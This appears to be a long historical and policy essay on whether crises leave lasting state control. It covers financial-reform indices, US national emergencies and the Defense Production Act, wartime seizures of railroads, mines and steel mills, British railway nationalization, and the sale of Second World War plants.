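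Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody, then economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), built an index of financial reform. Their results suggested that balance-of-payments crises encouraged liberalization while banking crises reversed it. *Financial crises and liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to 94 countries from 1973 to 2015. Its index runs from 0 to 1, averages 0.58, and covers areas such as credit controls, capital controls and state ownership of banks.

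Saka and colleagues first compared each country's average score in the five years before a crisis with its average in the five years starting with the crisis, allowing for the country's own trend. On average, government debt crises lowered the score by 0.064, currency crises by 0.036 and banking crises by 0.021, all small drops. They then estimated, for each of the ten years after a banking crisis, how far the crisis had moved a country's score from where it would otherwise have been. The gap stayed about the same for three years and had closed after five or six.

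State ownership of banks changed the most. It rose sharply as governments took over failing banks, then returned to normal after about six years. In some countries it ended up lower than it would have been without the crisis. Saka and colleagues found no clear effect of either kind within the European Union, where the sample was small.

In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the same researchers argued that the quick recovery fits governments using controls as a temporary remedy. If crises had left politics deadlocked, the controls should have lasted. Their results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a researcher will see more state control two years after a banking crisis but may see no increase after eight.

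This is the strongest statistical evidence against a general ratchet, and it includes actual takeovers of firms. But much of the world was liberalizing finance and selling state banks during these decades. Governments that resumed these policies had investors to sell to and foreign examples to follow, which they might not have had in the 1940s.

### Regulation and legal power

Several of these studies measured regulation separately, so they allow a partial test of Higgs's objection that spending figures miss the scope of government power.

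Higgs was right that spending is a poor measure of government power. Young and Bologna's 2016 article found that regulation fell after inflation and currency crises, although most effects on government were insignificant. Saka and colleagues found changes in bank ownership and capital controls that might barely show up in a government budget. Higgs also expected a better measure to show the ratchet, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bjørnskov and Rode found that regulation rose after crises, especially under left-wing governments, and sometimes stayed high. In the other two studies, it fell or returned to normal.

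The long American record is uncertain for the same reason. Holcombe noted in a later *Cato Journal* article that the federal government may have grown more in the nineteenth century if one counts regulation as well as spending. If so, the change in the early twentieth century was less abrupt than it looks from spending alone.

Counting rules directly should help future studies. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* presents yearly data on regulatory restrictions in the American states and reports that those related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41 percent from 2019 to 2020 and by 0.72 percent from 2020 to 2021. The article calls this ratcheting, but the pandemic had not ended by 2021, so the figures show only the expansion.

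These tests cannot address part of Higgs's objection, because neither a budget nor a typical index of regulation would change on the day Congress repealed the president's wartime power to seize railroads.

### From the whole state to a single firm

These studies are good evidence that world wars were often followed by larger government. They also make it doubtful that every economic crisis has the same effect. Neither finding is much help in working out when a government returns a firm it has taken over.

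Suppose a government spends 1,000 a year, takes over a firm and covers its losses of 5. Three years later it returns the firm to its owners and drops every rule it had imposed, but it has also raised pensions by 50. Spending is now 1,050, which looks like a ratchet although the control has ended completely. If the government instead keeps the firm, which now covers its costs from sales, and cuts defense by 100, spending falls, which looks like a retreat although the government still controls the firm.

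Data on ownership are more relevant, but they still cover whole countries rather than individual firms. Saka and colleagues write that governments sold the additional banks they had acquired, but their index measures only how much of the banking sector the state owns. A government could bring that figure back to normal by selling banks it had owned for decades and keeping the ones it had just seized. An ownership index also misses operating control, so it would have shown no change when the US government took over the railroads in 1917 or returned them in 1920.

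## How long emergency laws last

Emergency laws carry dates, so one can count the powers that have outlasted the events behind them. Congress had no such count in the early 1970s, when a Senate committee set out to study the effects of ending the country's one known national emergency. President Harry Truman had declared it in 1950 in response to "communist imperialism." *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reports that the committee discovered three more. President Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and over currency and trade in 1971. The oldest was the bank emergency that President Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933, as Little recounts for History.com.

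The National Emergencies Act of 1976 cancelled the powers that rested on these declarations, with a two-year delay. Emergencies between 7 and 45 years old ended together in September 1978, long after the crises that prompted them. The legal scholar Elizabeth Goitein, quoted by Little, traces the reform to Watergate, the bombing of Cambodia and the exposure of the FBI's covert campaign against domestic political groups. This fits the theory that changed convictions can end many old controls at once. The trade embargo on Cuba, which drew on Truman's emergency, survived because Congress let presidents renew it each year.

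### How Congress lost its majority vote

Under the 1976 act, a president who declares an emergency must name the statutes he intends to use. Under the U.S. Code, each emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days. At first, Congress could end an emergency early by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

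The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) meant that Congress could no longer end an emergency by concurrent resolution. An immigration law let either chamber of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to let a deportable person stay, and the House had done this in the case of Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that such a vote was legislation, so it had to pass both chambers and then go to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

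With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could once end an emergency. The president can now veto their decision, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

The difference mattered in 2019, after President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. Under the original rule, the emergency would have ended that March.

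The effect of *Chadha* is otherwise hard to isolate. Before the ruling, presidents had declared only two emergencies under the act, both over Iran, and Congress never tried to end either. The Council on Foreign Relations has documented a rise in the number of economic emergencies in force since the mid-1980s, as one would expect if Congress had lost its main check. But presidents were also imposing more sanctions on particular people and groups, and new sanctions programs often needed new declarations.

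### Emergencies in force

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. At least 47 were then in force, meaning they were less than a year old or the president had renewed them within the past year. The oldest dates from November 14, 1979, when President Jimmy Carter blocked Iranian government property ten days after the seizure of the U.S. embassy in Tehran. The median age was 11 years (April 2015). The list shows no renewal notice for six others from 2024 and 2025. Counting those as in force raises the total to 53 and lowers the median age to about seven and a half years (November 2018).

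Counting the emergencies in force on a single day makes the typical emergency look longer than it is, because the count leaves out short ones that have already ended. Grouping declarations by the date they were made corrects for this.

| Period of declaration | Declarations | Clearly in force in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–2000 | 29 | 6 |
| 2001–2010 | 17 | 10 |
| 2011–2020 | 23 | 16 |
| 2021–June 2026 | 22 | 15, plus 6 uncertain |

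Most of the early emergencies ended. The one over South Africa lasted from 1985 to 1991, and the one over Panama from 1988 to 1990. Some endings changed little. In 1994, for example, a broad emergency over weapons of mass destruction replaced two narrower ones. Later emergencies have tended to last longer. Of the 17 declared from 2001 to 2010, 12 lasted at least 15 years, compared with 9 of the 29 declared by 2000.

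Renewing an emergency takes little effort. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the official notice justified the renewal by stating that "the terrorist threat continues."

An emergency can also stay in force after the government stops using it. In 2003 President George W. Bush declared one to protect Iraq's development fund. President Barack Obama ended its working provisions in 2014 but left the declaration in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

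Most of the emergencies in force support sanctions against foreign governments, groups or individuals. These targets cannot vote in American elections, and few Americans have a strong reason to defend them. The owners of a seized American company would be much better placed to lobby and sue, so how long sanctions last is weak evidence of how long a government would keep control of such a company.

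### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act applies more directly to private firms. It lets the president direct industrial output for national defense and make American companies put government orders first. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, with an expiry date.

The original act also gave the government powers closer to a takeover, letting it requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, Congress let all of these powers expire in 1953, the year of the armistice. It kept the powers to put government orders first and to finance production, along with a set of general provisions.

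Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals of the rest of the Defense Production Act since 1950, or about one every 17 months. Presidents have also found new uses for the act. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that an ever-wider definition of national defense has turned a war measure into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists uses for COVID-19, clean energy and mineral production. The act has also been part of policy toward AI labs since 2023. Presidents still use it for its original purpose too. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to rebuild weapon stocks after the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

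Congress has let the act lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During the second lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not sign new contracts with priority status or add that status to existing ones. The lapse did not release firms from contracts that already had priority status, and agencies could arguably still place new orders under them.

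Congress revived the act in November 2025 with an expiry date of January 30, 2026, and in December moved that date to September 30, 2026. A bill pending in August would have added five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes spending under the act in late October, but agencies can carry out earlier contracts after a lapse, so the spending does not establish that Congress had extended the act again. The act's legal status after September 30 is uncertain.

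Four sections of the act do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them covers the review of foreign investments in American companies and lets the president block those investments on national security grounds. Congress added this power in 1988, and it lapsed with the rest of the act in 1990. When Congress revived the act the next year, it made the review power permanent.

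### Powers that ended

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the FBI obtain secret court orders for business records. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the section did not authorize this. Congress banned bulk collection the next month and extended the section again. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the section lapsed. Investigators could still use it in cases that had begun before the lapse, and the narrower power over business records that had existed before 2001 came back into force.

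As of February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 joint resolutions to end national emergencies, but Congress had ended only one emergency this way, the COVID-19 emergency that Trump declared in March 2020. President Joe Biden signed the resolution on April 10, 2023, about a month before his administration had planned to end the emergency on May 11. A separate public health emergency, under a different law, ended on May 11. Because Biden already planned to end the national emergency, the resolution does not show that Congress could have overruled a president who wanted to continue it.

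Courts can block the use of an emergency power without ending the emergency. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets presidents regulate many economic transactions during a declared emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, and Trump ordered an end to them the same day. But in March he renewed the emergency over trade deficits, which had been the basis for the broadest tariffs. The number of emergencies in force therefore stayed the same, although the president had lost the power that mattered most to importers.

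A control can also continue after the statute that authorized it expires. The Brennan Center's list contains six emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations," declared between 1983 and 2001. Each time, the Export Administration Act had expired or was about to, and the president used emergency powers to keep its restrictions on exporters in force. The last of these emergencies was still in effect in June 2026, although Congress had passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

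### Whether expiry dates lead to real review

The National Emergencies Act was meant to ensure regular review of emergencies as well as an expiry date. Under the act, every six months each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli said in the 1975 debate that Congress was "deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem. But Congress treats the vote as optional. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 under Frank Church, who had helped lead the committee behind the act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until the 2005–2006 Congress, when a member introduced a resolution to end an emergency.

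The yearly expiry date has had a little more effect. Presidents seem never to have renewed the emergencies over swine flu in 2009 and critical minerals in 2020, so both apparently lapsed by default. But the president gains power from an emergency and can renew it by issuing a short notice. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), write that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks."

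An emergency law should be harder to renew when Congress must vote than when a president only has to give notice, but Congress can avoid a separate vote by putting the renewal in a larger bill. It revived the Defense Production Act in November 2025 through the law that ended a government shutdown, then extended it in December through the yearly defense bill. Members who voted for those bills did not necessarily support the act. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that an extension of five or six years saves Congress work, while a short one gives members more time to consider changes.

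Companies sometimes press for a law's renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks and utilities wanted to extend through 2035 a law that protects them from liability when they share information about cyberattacks. A stopgap keeps those protections in force until December 11, 2026. The law is not an emergency control, but it shows how companies can come to defend an arrangement with the state.

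Section 215 is the best example here of an expiry date that led to real change, but its earlier renewals left bulk collection in place. Congress banned the practice only after a leak and an adverse court ruling. The deadline gave opponents leverage once they knew what the government was doing. One case cannot show how much expiry dates matter in general. A comparison of many laws would be hard to interpret, because legislators tend to put expiry dates on powers they already distrust, and those powers might end more often even if the dates had no effect.

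Members of both parties have proposed stricter limits on national emergencies, which would end after 30 days unless both chambers of Congress voted to approve them. A majority in either chamber could then end an emergency by voting against it, even if the president wanted to keep it.

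## Wartime takeovers of private firms, from the 1917 railroads to the 1952 steel mills

The Federal Control Act of March 1918, which set the terms of the wartime railroad takeover, required federal control to end within 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. Such a deadline is of little use if the event that starts the clock does not happen. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not proclaim a separate treaty with Germany until November 1921. By that reckoning, the government could have kept the railroads until August 1923. It returned them in March 1920, so something other than the deadline must have ended federal control.

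### Why the government took the railroads

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, railroad executives promised to run their lines as a single system. They set up a joint War Board and obeyed its orders, but the arrangement did not work because each executive kept serving his own customers, according to Dixon's *Railroads and Government* (1922). A railroad that sent traffic over a rival's emptier line lost the revenue, because federal law barred competing railroads from pooling their earnings, and the Justice Department was already asking about their agreements. The War Board did not order the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities until November 24.

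By then freight was piling up in the East, though not west of Chicago. Government officials had made the congestion worse by issuing so many priority tags that at times they covered more than 80 percent of the freight on the rails. The Army and Navy had also taken many coastal ships, which pushed more cargo onto the railroads, and the winter was exceptionally severe.

Dixon thought the railroads might have cleared the traffic themselves if Congress had suspended the antitrust laws. Money and wages were harder problems. The companies needed to borrow for new equipment just as the government was asking investors to put their savings into war loans, and railroad workers wanted raises to match those in other industries. On December 26 Wilson (1917) proclaimed that the government would take possession of the railroads at noon on December 28. In a statement the same day, *Government Assumption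 of Control of Transportation Systems*, he called the conflict "a war of resources no less than of men."

### The rent

The Federal Control Act let the president promise each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could be promised up to $10 million a year, however much traffic it carried during the war. The government kept any surplus, bore any loss, and had to return the property in substantially as good repair as it had found it. A company that refused these terms could take up to 90 percent of the estimated payment and claim the rest before a board of referees, then in the Court of Claims.

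Under these terms, the companies survived, kept their boards and shareholders, and could go on paying their regular dividends. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary and first Director General of Railroads, filled the senior posts with experienced railroad managers, according to Financial History (2024), though he told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies. Congress also specified in the act that it was emergency legislation and did not commit the government to any future policy on ownership.

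### Two plans to keep control

A month after the armistice of November 1918, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control to January 1924. His argument was largely about investment. The government had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 before the fighting stopped, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* (1919), but its legal authority for this was the necessity of war. McAdoo thought that 21 months was too short to plan and carry out a national program, and that five years would also let the country see how unified operation worked in peacetime.

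Dixon saw some merit in the idea but expected it to end in nationalization. The government had scattered freight cars around the country regardless of who owned them. The companies' debts to the Treasury were growing, and a guaranteed income gave them little reason to economize. Dixon argued that after five more years the individual railroads might never be able to separate again, an example of Pierson's path dependence within a single industry.

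The railroad unions wanted to go further. Under the Plumb Plan, named after their lawyer Glenn Plumb, the government would have bought the railroads and leased them to a new corporation with fifteen directors. The president, the operating officials, and the other employees would each have appointed five. The government and the workforce would have split any surplus equally. If the government's share exceeded 5 percent of gross revenue, the Interstate Commerce Commission would have had to cut rates.

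Neither plan had much support in Congress. By December 20, 1918, the railroad executives had agreed to campaign for the prompt return of their lines, according to the newspaper report *Railway Chiefs Want Roads Back*. Insurance companies and savings banks that held railroad bonds also organized, and with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce they supplied most of the rate section of the eventual law. In May 1919 Wilson told Congress that he would return the railroads at the end of the year. On December 24 he set the date at March 1, 1920, although the House and Senate had not yet reconciled their bills. He signed the compromise, the Transportation Act, on February 28.

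### What it cost

Estimates of the government's loss rose as claims came in. Walker Hines, McAdoo's successor, put it at about $900 million in April 1920. In a later report to President Calvin Coolidge, Director General James Davis estimated that the 26 months of federal operation had cost $1,123.5 million, according to Time. Congress also guaranteed the companies their wartime income for six months after the handover while they recovered, which cost another $536 million. The total was about $1.66 billion, almost a third of which was the cost of ending control.

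The companies also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance, partly as a bargaining position. Dixon reported that by July 1921 Davis had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million.

The loss is weak evidence that the government ran the railroads badly, because it had raised wages and kept rates too low to cover its costs. Private managers did no better at first. The Federal Reserve Board's *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921) reported that the large railroads' net earnings fell from $516 million in 1919 to $62 million in 1920, when the railroads were under private control for ten months.

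### What the Transportation Act left behind

In 1920 the U.S. Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could already cap railroad rates, set minimum rates as well. It also required the Commission to aim for rates that would earn the railroads as a group a fair return on their property. For the first two years Congress fixed that return at 5.5 percent, plus up to half a percentage point for improvements. Railroads now needed the Commission's approval for almost any new stock or bond issue.

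The act reversed earlier policy on mergers. Federal law had been meant to keep railroads competing, which was one reason voluntary cooperation failed in 1917. Congress now told the Commission to plan how to consolidate the industry into a limited number of systems, and it exempted approved mergers from the antitrust laws. It also created a Railroad Labor Board, with three members each for the workers, the companies and the public, to rule on disputes over pay and working conditions.

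| Power created or enlarged in 1920 | What became of it | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad Labor Board | Congress replaced it with a system based on mediation in 1926 | 6 years |
| Recapture of half of each railroad's earnings above 6 percent | Congress repealed it retroactively in 1933 | 13 years |
| Duty to plan mergers | Congress dropped the duty in 1940 but kept the need for approval | 20 years |
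| Wider control over rates | Congress loosened it in 1976 and removed most of it in 1980 | 60 years |
| Approval of new stocks and bonds | Congress ended it when it abolished the Commission in 1995 | 75 years |

Recapture and the Labor Board, the two most novel intrusions, were among the first to be abolished. Not all the later changes reduced federal involvement. The *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933*, which repealed recapture, also created a federal coordinator for the industry during the Depression.

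The Railroad Administration, which had run the trains, survived until July 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Coolidge (1925) appointed a new Director General when Davis resigned. But after March 1920 the agency only settled accounts. A study that measured state control by whether the agency survived would count nineteen years of control after the government had stopped running the railroads.

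### Why the railroads went back

The railroads seem to have been returned mainly because the companies had survived. The government knew whom to hand each line to, and the owners and their creditors had a draft law ready. Dixon also described widespread public impatience with wartime controls, which left McAdoo's proposal to extend federal control without popular support.

The need for money also helped, because the government paid rent and covered losses and so had to keep returning to Congress for funds. In March 1919 a Senate filibuster blocked a $750 million appropriation, and the Railroad Administration had to delay paying its bills and cut back improvements until July. The appropriation worked somewhat like a renewal vote, which the Federal Control Act did not require.

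The deadline never came into force, but because of it McAdoo needed a new law to get his five years. Other explanations for the railroads' return are weaker. The courts did not force it, since the Supreme Court had upheld the government's powers during the takeover. McAdoo and Hines both asked for more time and failed to get it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies prolong their own controls. The workers, who had gained higher pay and national agreements on working conditions, campaigned for public ownership but had to settle for the Labor Board.

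Higgs's theory that experience wins people over to state control fits regulation better than it fits government operation. Experience with government operation helped to end it and to strengthen regulation. Dixon wrote that the reaction against government operation turned into almost unanimous support for much more extensive regulation.

### Telephones and telegraphs

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had long wanted the Post Office to own the telephone and telegraph systems. Congress authorized a government takeover of them in July 1918, and Burleson took charge at the end of the month. He had the same opportunity as McAdoo to argue for permanent control, and a stronger wish to do so. Congress nevertheless ended government control at midnight on July 31, 1919, after exactly a year.

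The telephone and telegraph companies had also survived government control, but the government lost far less on them than on the railroads, so a takeover can be reversed without heavy losses to the Treasury. The government also returned the lines less than nine months after the armistice, compared with almost sixteen for the railroads, probably because Congress felt no need to redesign telephone regulation first.

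Some effects of Burleson's control outlasted it. He had raised long-distance rates and introduced a standard charge for connecting new customers. Congress let his telephone rates stand for up to four months unless public authorities changed them sooner, which gave the companies time to ask state regulators to keep them. In 1921 Congress also let telephone companies merge, exempt from the antitrust laws, if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. But the American Telephone and Telegraph Company had sought to consolidate the industry before the war, so it is doubtful how much the takeover contributed.

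### Seizures to settle labor disputes

Martorelli notes that the United States did not take over the railroads when it entered the Second World War, as it had in 1917. Presidents instead seized dozens of plants, mines and transport companies, mostly to stop or prevent strikes. In many cases the existing managers stayed on and the government's role was largely formal.

Under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, the government had to return a seized plant within 60 days after the plant regained its earlier productive efficiency. The government's authority to seize plants under the act ended when the president proclaimed the end of hostilities, and its authority to operate them ended six months later. The table lists some of the best-known seizures, including three made under other powers.

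| Seizure | Dates | Length | What preceded the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation | June–July 1941 | 3 weeks | Work resumed and the parties settled |
| Railroads | December 1943–January 1944 | 3 weeks | The unions accepted a wage settlement |
| Montgomery Ward, a retailer | December 1944–October 1945 | 10 months | The war ended |
| Soft-coal mines | May 1946–June 1947 | 13 months | The legal authority expired |
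| Railroads | August 1950–May 1952 | 21 months | The unions and companies settled |

These seizures tended to last as long as the disputes that prompted them. At Montgomery Ward, the dispute continued because the chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow government orders on union membership. Soldiers had carried him out of his office during an earlier seizure in April 1944. Returning the business would have let him refuse again, which gave the government a reason to keep control that it lacked when workers and managers had settled their dispute.

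The expiry date for government control took effect at the coal mines, unlike at the railroads in 1920. President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the government gave up the mines six months later, on June 30, 1947. A deadline tied to a president's proclamation can still be delayed, but it does not depend on the Senate approving a treaty.

The mines also show that a short seizure can have lasting effects. Within days of taking them, the government signed a contract with the miners' union that set up a welfare and retirement fund, paid for by a levy of five cents on each ton of coal. The owners had resisted such a fund, but when they got the mines back they agreed to continue it at ten cents a ton. Disputes over who should pay for miners' health care were still reaching the Supreme Court in the 1990s.

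Seizures that changed less were easier to undo. Truman's railroad order, held in the Truman Library, required the government to follow existing transport, labor and safety laws unless the order or its director provided otherwise. Owners could also recover losses. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court awarded a mining company $2,241.26 for a wage increase the government had imposed while it held the mine in 1943.

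### The steel mills

On April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger American troops fighting in Korea. He did not rely on a statute. Two laws let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to act, but Congress neither approved nor ended the seizure.

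The companies sued at once. A federal judge ruled for them on April 29, and on June 2 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. Truman returned the mills on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

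The 1952 steel ruling is the clearest case here of a court ending state control by itself. The government still wanted the mills, the Korean War was still going on, and the labor dispute was unsettled. The ruling fits the expectation that courts help owners most when an executive acts without clear statutory backing. Such a ruling would have done little for the railroads in 1918, because Congress had authorized that takeover.

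*Youngstown* also helped owners by making later seizures harder to defend, but it may not be the only reason seizures declined. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Railroad Policy Under President Eisenhower*, Dwight Eisenhower said during the 1952 campaign that he had protested in 1946 when Truman planned to draft railroad strikers into the Army under Eisenhower's command. As president, Eisenhower responded to a railroad dispute in April 1953 with a mediation board and a 60-day cooling-off period.

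### British railways after two wars

All the firms in the American cases went back to their owners, so those cases cannot show what leads a state to keep the firms it takes over. British railways allow that comparison, because the state took control of them by similar means in both world wars but returned them only after the first.

In August 1914 the British government took control of the railways under an 1871 law. A committee of railway managers ran the system, and the companies received the same net income as in 1913. In September 1939 the government again worked through a managers' committee, and from 1941 it paid the companies a fixed sum of about £43 million a year. Shareholders still owned the companies both times. The first period of control lasted seven years and the second a little over eight, so length can hardly explain why the two ended differently.

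Nationalizing Britain's railways was a real possibility after the First World War. In December 1918 Winston Churchill, then a minister, told an election audience that the government had decided to do it. A bill the following year would have let the government buy the railways, but Parliament removed that power. Government control ended in August 1921. The Railways Act of that month paid the companies £60 million to settle their claims and merged most of them, more than a hundred in all, into four large groups from 1923. As in the United States, the owners got their railways back along with a planned consolidation and a new system for setting rates.

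In 1945 the Labour Party won a large majority on a program that included public ownership of inland transport. Parliament passed the Transport Act in 1947, and the four railways became state property on January 1, 1948. The companies' shareholders received government-guaranteed stock in exchange.

The change of government most likely explains the different outcome. Labour also nationalized the Bank of England and the gas industry, neither of which the state had operated during the war, so nationalization did not require prior state operation. Wartime control probably made the railways easier to nationalize, though, since private managers had not run them independently for eight years.

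Other differences weaken the comparison. The railways had earned poor returns in the 1930s, and by 1945 they needed heavy investment to make up for wartime wear. The 1921 act that returned them to private hands after the first period of control also merged more than a hundred companies into four, which may have made them easier to nationalize a generation later.

### How much a few cases can prove

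A government can run a whole industry for two years and still give it back against the wishes of the officials in charge, as the United States did with its railroads. Britain's railway owners kept their title and collected rent throughout state control, but still lost their property at the end. The survival of private owners therefore does not guarantee a return. It is unclear whether a return requires it, because the owners survived in all of these cases.

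These cases cannot show how often governments return the firms they take. Dozens of wartime seizures ended in return, but most were meant only to settle a dispute, and the government usually had no use for the firm afterward. Counting each one as separate evidence would make return look more certain than it is. The larger takeovers are too few to average, and historians have studied them partly because they were unusual.

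Unlike the spending statistics, these takeovers show who tried to keep control and what stopped them. Congress rejected McAdoo's attempt to keep control of the railroads, and the courts ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

Most of the longer takeovers also ended after a victory with a clear date. The exceptions were the railroads Truman seized in 1950 and the steel mills he seized in 1952, which were returned while the Korean War was still being fought. A labor settlement ended the railroad seizure, and a court order ended the steel seizure. Neither return depended on officials agreeing that the emergency was over.

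## State-built plants and networks handed to private operators

The factories that the US government built for the Second World War had no previous owners to take them back, unlike the railroads it returned in 1920, so one might expect the government to have kept them longer.

The US government mostly did not keep the war plants it had financed in the Second World War, at a cost of about $15 billion. *Disposition of Surplus War Property* (Steinmeyer, 1969) reports that by March 1949 the agency selling them had only $374 million worth, at original cost, without a buyer or tenant, though the armed services had kept many plants for themselves. This was partly because the contractors who ran the plants during the war often filled the role of a former owner, which state-built plants lacked.

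### The war plants

Manufacturers had not wanted to pay for these factories because they had had idle capacity for a decade and remembered how abruptly the government had cancelled its contracts after the First World War. In 1940 officials offered tax write-offs over five years, which helped only firms that expected profits. The government then offered to repay the cost of a plant in sixty installments, but the firm had to borrow the money first, and its bank counted the debt against its ordinary credit.

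The Defense Plant Corporation, which the government set up in August 1940, solved the problem by paying for a factory, keeping the title and leasing it to a company to run. American Affairs describes this as dividing the risk: the state took the risk that the plant would be worthless in peacetime, and the company took the risk of operating it. Cost-plus contracts left the company with little operating risk. Many leases also gave the operator an option to buy the plant. If the operator declined, title generally passed to the War or Navy Department, according to an archival description of the leases posted by the Environmental Protection Agency.

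*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) reports that the U.S. government had spent $15.9 billion on industrial plant by the end of World War II, including $7 billion on new factories that it owned and contractors ran. Jesse Jones, who had overseen the program, put the Defense Plant Corporation's share of national capacity at 71 percent for aircraft and their engines and 96 percent for synthetic rubber. Business leaders feared competition from state factories, and Congress required the government to sell them where it could. The *Surplus Property Act of 1944* listed the common defense among its aims, along with restoring "free independent private enterprise."

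Garin and Rothbaum found that 18 large plants sold by early 1947 brought about 40 percent of their construction cost. Many were too big for peacetime and needed rebuilding. Ford declined to buy the Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan, which had cost $95 million, and it eventually went to General Motors.

Two oil pipelines from Texas to the East Coast, the Big Inch and Little Big Inch, did much better. When the government required buyers to use them for petroleum, the best bid with adequate financing was $66 million. The government rejected it and called for new bids that allowed natural gas as well. In February 1947 the Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation bought both lines for $143.1 million, within $2 million of their original cost. The price was more than double the earlier bid, apparently because the lines could now carry natural gas.

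Military need slowed the sales. Time reported that during the war an official of the Defense Plant Corporation told a Senate committee he could not mark any plant for sale because the armed forces might want it again the next day. The same worry returned with the Cold War, and in August 1947 Congress required buyers of 178 designated plants to agree to let the government recall them in a national emergency. In April 1948, after Representative Lyndon Johnson complained that the country was selling factories it might soon need, President Truman froze all industrial sales for thirty days. The recall terms discouraged buyers, but by March 1949 the government had sold 100 of the restricted plants and leased 38, while 41 were still neither sold nor leased.

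Plants that made ammunition and other ordnance had no customer except the military, and the state kept most of them and had private companies run them. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted 79 contractor-operated plants that the Defense Department still owned in 1981, though some may have been built after the war. The department later sold 16 of them.

Congress also hoped that the sales would help small firms and weaken dominant ones. Aluminum was the best-known success. Officials thought that Alcoa had too much of the market, so they sold its rivals many of the plants it had run. The attorney general likewise blocked the sale of two oxygen plants to the two companies that controlled the industry, but no one else wanted the plants, so the state kept them. Cain and Neumann (1981) concluded in *Planning for Peace* that the disposal program as a whole probably did not reduce industrial concentration.

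### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia had cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, so the government built a synthetic rubber industry. After the war, it sold the outlying plants and most of those making styrene, a chemical with many other uses, but found too few buyers for the core of the industry. A White House report in January 1950 proposed limiting how much capacity any one company could buy and offering small firms easier terms. Then the Korean War began. In a January 1952 message held by the Truman Library, Truman advised against anything that could interfere with production while the fighting continued and the rubber stockpile was below its target.

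President Eisenhower signed a disposal law in August 1953, his first year in office, and a three-member commission invited offers that November. The plants had cost between $500 million and $550 million. Time reported an early asking price of $350 million and later put the plants' remaining book value at $160 million. The commission received proposals from 35 bidders, negotiated for seven months, and recommended a set of sales in January 1955. It said the prices were about 99 percent of the plants' replacement cost after depreciation and obsolescence.

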